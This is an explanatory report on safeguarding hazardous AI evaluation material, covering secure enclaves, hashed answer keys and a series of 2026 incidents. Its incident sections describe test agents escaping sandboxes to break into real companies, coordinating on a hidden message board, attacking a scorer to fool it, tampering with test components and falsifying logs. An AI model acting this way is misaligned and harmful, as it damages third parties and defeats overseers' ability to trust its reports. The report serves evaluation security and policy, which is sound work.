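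Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician could not vouch for the score until Epoch tested the model on the holdout. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can gain an advantage without training on a test, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model.

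Epoch AI has continued to work with OpenAI and is now more open about the relationship. Its results page discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a 2026 audit of the test's data among its work with OpenAI.

A developer wants a high score on a mathematics test but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a high score could delay a release. A developer that has seen the questions could remove those topics from its training data and leave similar knowledge in place. Keeping some questions secret from the developer would help reveal this, because the model would do worse on the questions the developer had seen than on the secret ones. AILuminate's rules forbid a related trick, tuning a model to selectively refuse the test's topics, and violators risk a permanent ban.

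Developers can still help pay for tests, because good questions are expensive to produce. But a written contract should ban developers from training on the questions, and the question writers should know who is paying before they start. The evaluator should own the questions and keep some that no developer has seen. SecureBio's licensing income creates a milder version of the same conflict of interest, because the developers that buy its tests have a stake in the results.

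### What restriction costs outsiders

Restricted tests can influence public decisions even though few people can inspect them. Mueller and Donoughe say participants referred to the VCT throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology, and that all the leading developers have cited SecureBio's evaluations in their safety documents. A virologist outside the approved group who suspects some questions are flawed cannot check.

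Published reports often leave out details about testing that matter more to readers who can't rerun the test. Angulo and colleagues had two people review 41 documents from AI organisations and researchers. Only 13% stated how much effort the testers had put into drawing out the model's abilities, and none addressed all five routes of contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the criteria, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

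Restriction can also concentrate defensive work in companies that already have access. SecureBio has given leading developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter their models' training data. A university group or small company would have trouble building an equally good filter without similar material. The FrontierMath contract affected competition in a similar way, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share OpenAI's problems with anyone else.

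MLCommons reduces part of this drawback by letting developers apply to have their systems tested, so a small company can get a grade without seeing the official prompts. This doesn't help a critic who thinks the prompts themselves are bad. The owner of a sealed test could let qualified critics read the questions under supervision and publish their objections without the dangerous details.

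## The case for testing without handing over the model or the questions

Testing a closed model on the developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer, and zero data retention helps only if the developer keeps its promise and makes no mistakes. Sending the evaluator the weights keeps the questions private but means the developer loses control of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe protecting both sides as a challenge of "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

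The evaluator usually hands its questions to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a test private. They and others propose running the test in an environment where the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights.

### How a secure enclave works

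A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce digital signatures. Anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm they came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

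Encryption alone would not stop a dishonest program inside the enclave from copying out the questions, so each side has to know which program is running. As the software loads, the chip calculates a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. It then signs these hashes in a statement called an attestation. If the software is open source and every build is identical, either side can build its own copy and check that its hashes match the signed ones.

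OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has built a program called PySyft to manage the rest of the process. A test goes as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties request the attestation and compare it with the software they expect.
3. If necessary, each uploads a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that works with it.
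4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and the grading code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, without seeing the weights or questions. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should get it.

The code itself may contain trade secrets, so PySyft's developers let each party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

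Both parties also have to agree on what output may leave. If the only output is the number of correct answers out of 500, there are 501 possible scores, so each run reveals at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits, so grading code designed to leak the weights would need more than 3 billion runs. But if the output is 500 written answers of 5,000 characters each, the same code could disguise the weights as encrypted answers and copy the model in about 1,600 runs. A developer that allows written answers to leave should therefore limit their length and the number of runs, as well as check the code.

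### What the pilots tested

OpenMined ran a pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for their confidential material. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this pilot did not protect either side's real secrets.

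In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a model in an enclave on ordinary processors, without the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three public tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, and $5.80 on ordinary processors with one. The enclave itself therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from giving up the GPU. The model also ran about 100 times slower than on the GPU. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A similar drop on a test of dangerous knowledge would make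 the model look safer than it is.

In ordinary remote testing, an evaluator cannot easily tell which model is answering. The enclave design also helps with this problem, because the enclave publishes a signed record linking the score to a fingerprint of the model's weights. A customer could later check that the model they are using has the same fingerprint, but only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves.

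In August 2026, Google announced a test in which both the model and the test prompts were real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as the first of its kind for a proprietary model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI tested it with reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

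Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%, but they take this figure from an Nvidia article and report no measurement from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing. Their paper describes the procedure but gives no safety scores for Gemini.

The Gemini pilot also fell short of the full design. Gemini relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect everything, which it knew and accepted. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system because that requires private signing keys. Google's own service both signed and verified the attestation.

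Enclaves protect users only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against them. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested, so AVERI still had to trust it, although Google would have found it much harder to read the prompts secretly than to open an ordinary server log.

Larger models need several GPUs. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires 13 H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's system can encrypt the links between GPUs as well as the data inside them. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), up to eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can work together this way, but the user cannot yet verify the software and routing tables that connect them. The 2024 pilot's team also warned that the timing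 of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model.

### Hashed answer keys

An evaluator can protect an answer key without an enclave. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a hazardous test's questions with hashes of the answers.

Suppose a harmless test asks which chemical element has the symbol W. The evaluator runs the question and its answer, "tungsten", through a hash function and publishes the result, a string of apparently random characters. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the word. If a model answers "tungsten", its developer can repeat the calculation and confirm the answer by getting the same string. Including the question prevents an attacker from using one table of hashed answers for every question. The match has to be exact, so "Tungsten" with a capital letter, or the older name "wolfram", would count as wrong unless the rules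 standardised the answers first.

An attacker can still find a hashed answer by guessing. If the answer is a chemical element, anyone can hash the names of all 118 known elements and see which one matches. Bricman suggests slowing each guess with a calculation that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Even then, finding the element would take at most two hours, and finding a yes-or-no answer would take at most two minutes. Trying 100,000 chemical names would take one core 69 days, but 1,000 rented cores could finish in under two hours.

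AI models make guessing easier because they can put the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among a model's first 100 guesses, one core can find it within 100 minutes. A mediocre model therefore becomes more useful to the attacker, who can check its guesses against the hash to find the correct one.

Hashed keys work best for short, exact answers that are hard to guess, such as the standard name of an obscure chemical. They do not work for laboratory plans, which an expert has to mark against a rubric. The questions also remain public and could draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but this can distort the result. If only a tenth of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% while getting every dangerous one wrong.

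### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer that marks its own model against hashed answers can also lie about the score. A zero-knowledge proof could prevent this. It proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data used. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that the model with that fingerprint answered, for example, 412 of 500 questions correctly. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chipmaker.

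However, this kind of proof protects only the weights, because the developer would still need the questions to run the model on them. It also requires a lot of computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and the proof has to cover them all. Schnabl and colleagues say that proving outputs this way is orders of magnitude slower than using an enclave.

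### When the chip is the weak point

Enclaves have had serious hardware flaws. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a small device between a computer's processor and its memory, then uses the captured data to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker can also fake an Nvidia GPU's attestation, making the GPU appear protected when it is not. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the attack as cheap and three minutes long, though the attacker must also control the core of the operating system.

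Because the attack requires physical access, it matters who houses the machine. The Gemini pilot combined Intel's enclave technology with an Nvidia GPU in Google's cloud, so Google was better placed than AVERI to try a similar attack. A successful attack would have shown Google the prompts, which it would also have seen in an ordinary remote test. An enclave on the developer's premises therefore leaves the evaluator no worse off than ordinary access, unless the evaluator sends material it would otherwise have withheld. If the machine were at the evaluator's office, the same flaw could expose the weights. A cloud company independent of the developer and the evaluator would have less reason to cheat, but a successful attack there could expose both the weights and the questions.

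An unfiltered model is usually better tested on the developer's premises, because stolen weights would do more damage than a stolen list of refusal prompts. The evaluator should keep a dangerous answer key out of the enclave there unless the test cannot work without it. Repeating the test on enclaves from different manufacturers would make the score harder to fake, but as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a flaw in any one of them could then leak the data.

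### Experts, conversations and agents

Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. This is a minor inconvenience when the list of questions is fixed, but a serious one when testers keep changing their methods. If every change took 28 minutes to agree on, as in the 2024 pilot, 40 changes would take almost 19 hours of joint work.

The parties could avoid this by approving a chat program once and letting the tester type anything. But the developer could not read the conversation, so a dishonest tester could get help with a real attack from a helpful-only model and leave the developer no usable record. The parties could fix the prompts in advance, or keep an encrypted log that a regulator could open after a suspected breach.

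Human grading creates another difficulty because an enclave cannot protect an answer after it leaves. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them themselves. Dangerous answers from an unfiltered model would need the same careful storage as any other hazardous transcript. A second model inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only a score, but someone would have to check its grading. The parties could agree to release a small random sample to two vetted experts for that check. They would also have to decide whether the developer may see any failures, since it cannot fix a weakness if it sees only a lower score.

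Agents are even harder to test, because they need tools and often a network, while the enclave protects secrets by blocking outside connections. Even a web search could reveal part of a question. A small simulated network could run inside the enclave, but a large cyber test may need many machines. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain agents, because an agent that altered its test environment would change the fingerprint and stop the machine. But attestation normally records the software at launch, so catching later changes would require repeated checks.

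Enclaves may be more useful for studying a model's internal states. An approved program could examine them and release only a summary, giving the evaluator some of the benefits of AL3 without a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this indirect access "de facto white-box". They preferred on-site testing but considered it unfeasible at the time. OpenAI's embedded assessments have since made it a realistic alternative for at least a few evaluators.

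### Which tests fit now

Enclaves are ready for tests that run a fixed list of prompts on a model small enough for one GPU. They suit refusal tests because secrecy keeps the prompts out of training data and most answers from a well-protected model are harmless. They may suit multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge even better, because a program can mark the answers inside the enclave and release only the total score. Evaluators could then test a helpful-only model without anyone reading a dangerous answer.

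Long conversations with experts, repeated retraining and large cyber tests still work better through structured access or at the developer's offices. Google's researchers hope governments will use enclaves for highly sensitive tests, but an agency with classified questions would probably insist on keeping the machine on its own premises. The developer would then have to send encrypted weights to a building it does not control and rely on the chip to keep them secret. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides, and plans to use the results to help develop voluntary standards.

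## Where leaks and escapes have come from

Arguments about custody often assume that one type of holder is safer than the others, and public incidents are a rough test of that assumption. These incidents include two prominent model leaks and, since July 2026, a series of disclosed escapes. An escape can harm strangers even if nobody outside obtains the model, but Hurel and colleagues do not include escapes in their list of seven security risks for outside testing.

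### LLaMA and Mythos Preview

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak apparently came from one of the approved recipients, not from Meta's own storage. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had the weights for this to contain the leak.

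LLaMA was a base model, so it had no safety training to remove. It was also not trained to follow instructions, so it was not a helpful-only model. Its leak is still the closest public example of what would happen if a helpful-only model's weights got out.

The second leak involved access to a model, not its weights. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group got in that day through an Anthropic vendor's computing environment. The group worked out the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's others, and a contractor's employee appears to have helped. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group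 also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI models.

The leak became public on 21 April, after the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had been using the model for two weeks and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the problem extended beyond the vendor's environment. The group said it was only curious and had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but a criminal group would have had the same two weeks of access and no reason to disclose it.

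Anthropic could close this route once it knew about it, whereas Meta could not recall LLaMA. Keeping the weights in one place lets a developer cut off access, but only if somebody notices the leak. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". A count of approved organisations can therefore greatly understate how many people could leak a model.

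### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and datasets during an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym. In this test, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret text, or flag. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared server. Copies of the models, working as separate agents, found previously unknown flaws in that server. From 8 July the agents used the server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took passwords, some internal data and four private code repositories, as OpenAI describes in its technical report.

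OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents overloaded the shared server on 4 July, and OpenAI then found that the agents had taken administrator powers over it. The company rebuilt the server and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

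Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, cut off the agents' access by 13 July and disclosed the incident three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about activity inside its research systems. Its staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day, twelve days after the agents reached the internet.

OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring was on during the 20 September escape and caught it within 15 minutes.

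The clean-up also revealed a weakness in developer custody. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down what it believed was all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had since found. OpenAI describes no theft of weights, but it did not fully control its copies, because it needed another six days to find every running version.

### Irregular's test environment

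After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, all in tests that involved Irregular. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open.

In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The registry's security removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke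 into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to notify the three victim companies. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, the company found another set of tests with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

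The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude seemed to think the real internet was part of the simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

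In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world because every harmful action by the newer models followed a correct statement that the environment was simulated. Even 30% is far too high for a tester to rely on a model's restraint instead of a closed network.

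Anthropic's experiments also show that one set of monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. The live blocking monitors that Anthropic introduced after the incidents reliably caught such behaviour.

Irregular's environment had failed other developers too. OpenAI learned on 29 July, two days after Irregular heard from Anthropic, that one of its models had broken into a real website in the same way. Meta then confirmed that one of its Muse Spark models had attacked another company during an Irregular test. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also in an Irregular test. Google learned of this in July but disclosed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said its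 model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives several reasons why such a mistake is easy to miss. The firm's engineers normally check that a fictional company name does not match a real one, but they missed this little-known domain. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each assessment involves thousands of simulations or more. Because the models' task is to attack, the logs are full of attacks, and ordinary security software flags legitimate behaviour too. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

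Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, the one with the matching company name. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, which suggests the open connection affected more than one. The developers share some of the blame, because none of them checked that the environment was sealed before putting a model in it. Anthropic says it is handling the repairs as if it were solely responsible.

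### The British institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident between 25 and 28 July while testing seven models on two simulated networks. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

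In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because the test itself was not being monitored.

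The case belongs with the escapes because the agents acted against real people and services when they had permission to attack only the simulated networks. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, which is true, since the institute had deliberately given them open internet access. It acknowledges that it had once judged this access an acceptable risk and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

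The test also showed that one developer's model can make another's more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view. An evaluator shared by several developers should therefore separate the models it tests from each other as well as from the internet.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Type | Version of the model | Who held or ran it | What failed | Who noticed, and when |
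|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Leak of weights | Base model without safety training | Meta and approved researchers | A recipient apparently passed on the weights | The public, about a week after the announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leak of access | Restricted product | A vendor of Anthropic | Control over who could reach the model | Bloomberg, which reported it after two weeks |
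| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Escape that led to a leak of test files | Reduced-safeguard | OpenAI | Isolation of the test machines; the reasoning monitor was off | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI a week later |
| Claude models, January to July 2026 | Four escapes | Reduced-safeguard | Irregular and Anthropic | Internet connection left open by mistake | Anthropic, after as much as seven months |
| OpenAI model, disclosed August 2026 | Escape | Reduced-safeguard | Irregular | The same environment | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
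| AISI cyber test, July 2026 | Escape | Reduced-safeguard | AISI | Internet left open on purpose; no live monitoring | AISI, within three days |

A developer, a government institute and a contractor all failed within a few months, so the record doesn't support the claim that any one type of holder is safe. AISI contained its incident faster than the others, but partly because the agent used a route that was easy to notice. AISI had also taken the largest risk at the start. Strict rules don't guarantee safety either, since pathogen laboratories have had accidents despite them.

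Nobody has publicly described the leak or escape of a helpful-only model, but this is weak reassurance because such models are rarer and far fewer people use them. The models that escaped lacked outer safeguards such as classifiers, or had reduced refusals. If anything, safety training should make escapes less likely, but it did not prevent these.

Keeping the weights with the developer would not have prevented the escapes. An agent needs tools and a network connection to cause trouble, and it can have both while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Central custody protects against copying, but only a sealed test environment, monitored during the test, protects outsiders from the model.

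### Why the models went after test material

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, but they disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions directly from Hugging Face's database. In August, it still named looking up solutions online as a main driver. It called this reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

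Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Some tasks were probably impossible, because the software flaw the agent was supposed to exploit could not give access to the flag.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, gives a different motive. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they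 could fool it, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

METR's explanation fits better with the fact, which OpenAI also reports, that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI says agents kept going because of mistaken beliefs about the scorer. METR's evidence is limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 transcripts largely with the help of AI, and studied only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI set that scope and could redact the report, although METR says it noted any important information that was missing.

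The scale of the cooperation makes either motive more worrying. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others.

### Guarding test sets from the model being tested

Precautions for test sets usually guard against thieves, careless staff and developers who might train on the questions. The Hugging Face incident shows that they should also guard against the model being tested. The agents took a private 16-megabyte archive of CyberGym, a related cybersecurity test, encrypted it and uploaded it in five pieces to a public dataset. They also downloaded a much larger private CyberGym file, and one agent read ten protected rows of another evaluation dataset. The escape therefore led to a leak of test material at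 a company that was neither the developer nor the evaluator.

A model can also tamper with a test. One agent put an altered, easier copy of a CyberGym component on OpenAI's shared software server under the component's trusted name, to try to get its own target to load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the altered copy. If one had, its score would have been meaningless, and later tests might have used the same copy.

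Agents also falsified the records that evaluators rely on. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent made the log show a different result from the one its command would have produced. These were small trials, and METR warns that it may have missed more skilful falsifications. A grader who trusted such a transcript could wrongly conclude that a model had solved a task honestly.

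An evaluator can reduce these risks by keeping the answer key and the scorer on a separate machine that the model cannot reach, and by marking answers only after the run ends. Logs should go to storage that the model cannot change. The evaluator should also keep private test files off any shared platform that a model could reach with stolen passwords. Publishing the scoring code is riskier than it used to be, because the ExploitGym agents worked out the flags from public code.

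Better tests would also give models less reason to cheat. AISI had a problem similar to OpenAI's when a mistake in some of its prompts made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. Testers can check that every task has a solution and credit models that correctly report a broken task. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so making tasks solvable won't prevent all misbehavior.

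Testers may also be able to keep some safeguards on. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and the software around ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. If the prompt and software don't change the abilities being measured, a tester could keep them and switch off only the classifiers that block the task.

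These measures matter most for agents with tools. A helpful-only model that answers a virologist's questions in a chat window cannot look for the answer key. The risk returns if a biology test lets the model search databases, write code or run laboratory software.

### How the number of holders changes the odds

At the 2% yearly leak rate per holder used earlier, the chance of a leak in a given year is 2% if one organisation holds a full copy, about 18% if ten hold copies independently, and about 64% if fifty do. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, but they received access to the model, not copies of it.

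A test set, unlike a model's weights, can be divided among evaluators. If ten evaluators each hold a different tenth of the questions, a leak from one exposes only that tenth. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Chance that something leaks in a year | Chance that everything leaks | Average share of the set lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole set | 2% | 2% | 2% |
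| Ten holders with the whole set each | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Ten holders with a tenth each | 18% | Almost zero | 2% |
| Ten holders with a tenth each and a shared supplier | 10.5% | 1% | 2% |

Splitting the set reduces the average loss to a ninth of what it would be with ten full copies, but not below what it would be with a single holder. Compared with a single holder, splitting replaces a rare total loss with more frequent small ones. Whether that is better depends on how the harm grows with the share that leaks.

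Splitting the test set among several holders reduces the expected harm if the questions are most dangerous in combination, because together they describe a whole procedure. For example, if harm rises with the square of the share leaked, so that leaking a tenth of the set does a hundredth of the damage, the expected harm each year is about 0.24% of the maximum with ten separate parts, compared with 2% for a single holder. But if every part contains an answer that is enough to do most of the damage, splitting raises the expected harm towards 18%. The owner should therefore separate the steps of a dangerous procedure, and leave an answer that is dangerous on its own with a single holder.

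Shared suppliers undermine this calculation. In the last row of the table, half of each holder's 2% risk comes from a supplier that all ten use, such as a cloud company or a firm that builds test environments. The chance of any leak falls to 1 − 0.99^11, or 10.5%, because the holders' failures now tend to coincide. But each year there is a 1% chance that the supplier fails and the entire set leaks. If harm rises with the square of the share leaked, the expected harm is 1.1% of the maximum, more than four times what it was with independent holders.

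Irregular was a supplier of this kind. If four developers each had an independent 2% chance of an escape in a given year, the chance that all four would have one that year is about one in six million. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had identified Irregular as the common link between Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta before Google's case became public, and The Next Web (2026) called the pattern "a single point of failure". Hiring an outside evaluator had made each company's testing independent of its own staff, but still left it exposed to its competitors' mistakes.

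Failures at different evaluators can also come from the same model. Mythos 5 caused one of the incidents at Irregular and most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI, though the two organisations had set up their tests separately. A reckless model sent to six evaluators has six chances to find an open connection. An authority that approves evaluators should therefore ask which suppliers they share, and make sure that when one has an incident, the others are told before they run the same model.

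### Why there are no failure rates

The incidents provide some rates of harm per test run, but these vary widely. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. The tests were too different for this roughly 2,000-fold gap to show which organisation was more careful. Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of cyber test, while AISI ran long, difficult tasks with the internet open. Nine of AISI's ten harmful runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was with GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models had none in 44 runs. Some agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

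A low incident rate per run can still add up to a high risk for the organisation. If one simulation in 10,000 leads to an incident, an evaluator that runs 10,000 simulations has a 63% chance of at least one.

Calculating a yearly incident rate for each type of holder would require a complete count of incidents, which nobody has. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and missed a case the first time. Willison's list also includes a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software registry. Outside researchers made that attack public in September. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found traces of OpenAI's agents on its sites only when it searched for them.

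Leaks are probably even harder to count. The public learned about LLaMA and Mythos Preview because people who had the material chose to reveal it. A spy who copied weights would stay silent, and an agency that lost a classified test set might do the same. American pathogen laboratories must report losses and releases of the most dangerous agents, but AI developers have no equally clear duty for internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that breach.

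It is also unknown how many people and organisations have held unfiltered models or hazardous test sets, or for how long, because developers and governments do not publish this. With so few holders, even a record with no leaks would be weak evidence that the leak rate is low. If ten custodians had each held the material for three years without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% a year at the usual 95% confidence level, almost five times the 2% in these examples.

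## How much danger a leak would add

Even with a reliable leak rate, deciding how strict custody should be would require estimating the harm from a leak, because some leaks would be far more harmful than others. Guarding hazardous material costs money, slows testing and shuts out researchers, so it is worth doing only if a leak would let people do harm they could not already do.

### How to measure added danger

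The added danger of a leak depends on how many people would try to use the material, how much it would improve their chances, and how much harm each success would do:

added danger = attempts × (chance of success with the leaked material − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose 200 people attempt an attack. If 1% would succeed with public tools and 1.5% with a leaked model, the leak adds one successful attack. Evaluators who measured only what people can do with the leaked model would attribute all three successes to the leak. The "chance without it" must account for everything a criminal can already use, including open-weight models and chatbots that can be jailbroken.

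The danger a leak would add also depends on who gets the material. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a person's skills and resources to a partly built ladder that AI can add rungs to. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges. The same leaked model could therefore be nearly useless to a novice without a laboratory and very useful to a trained team that lacks one skill.

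### Weights, access, questions and answers

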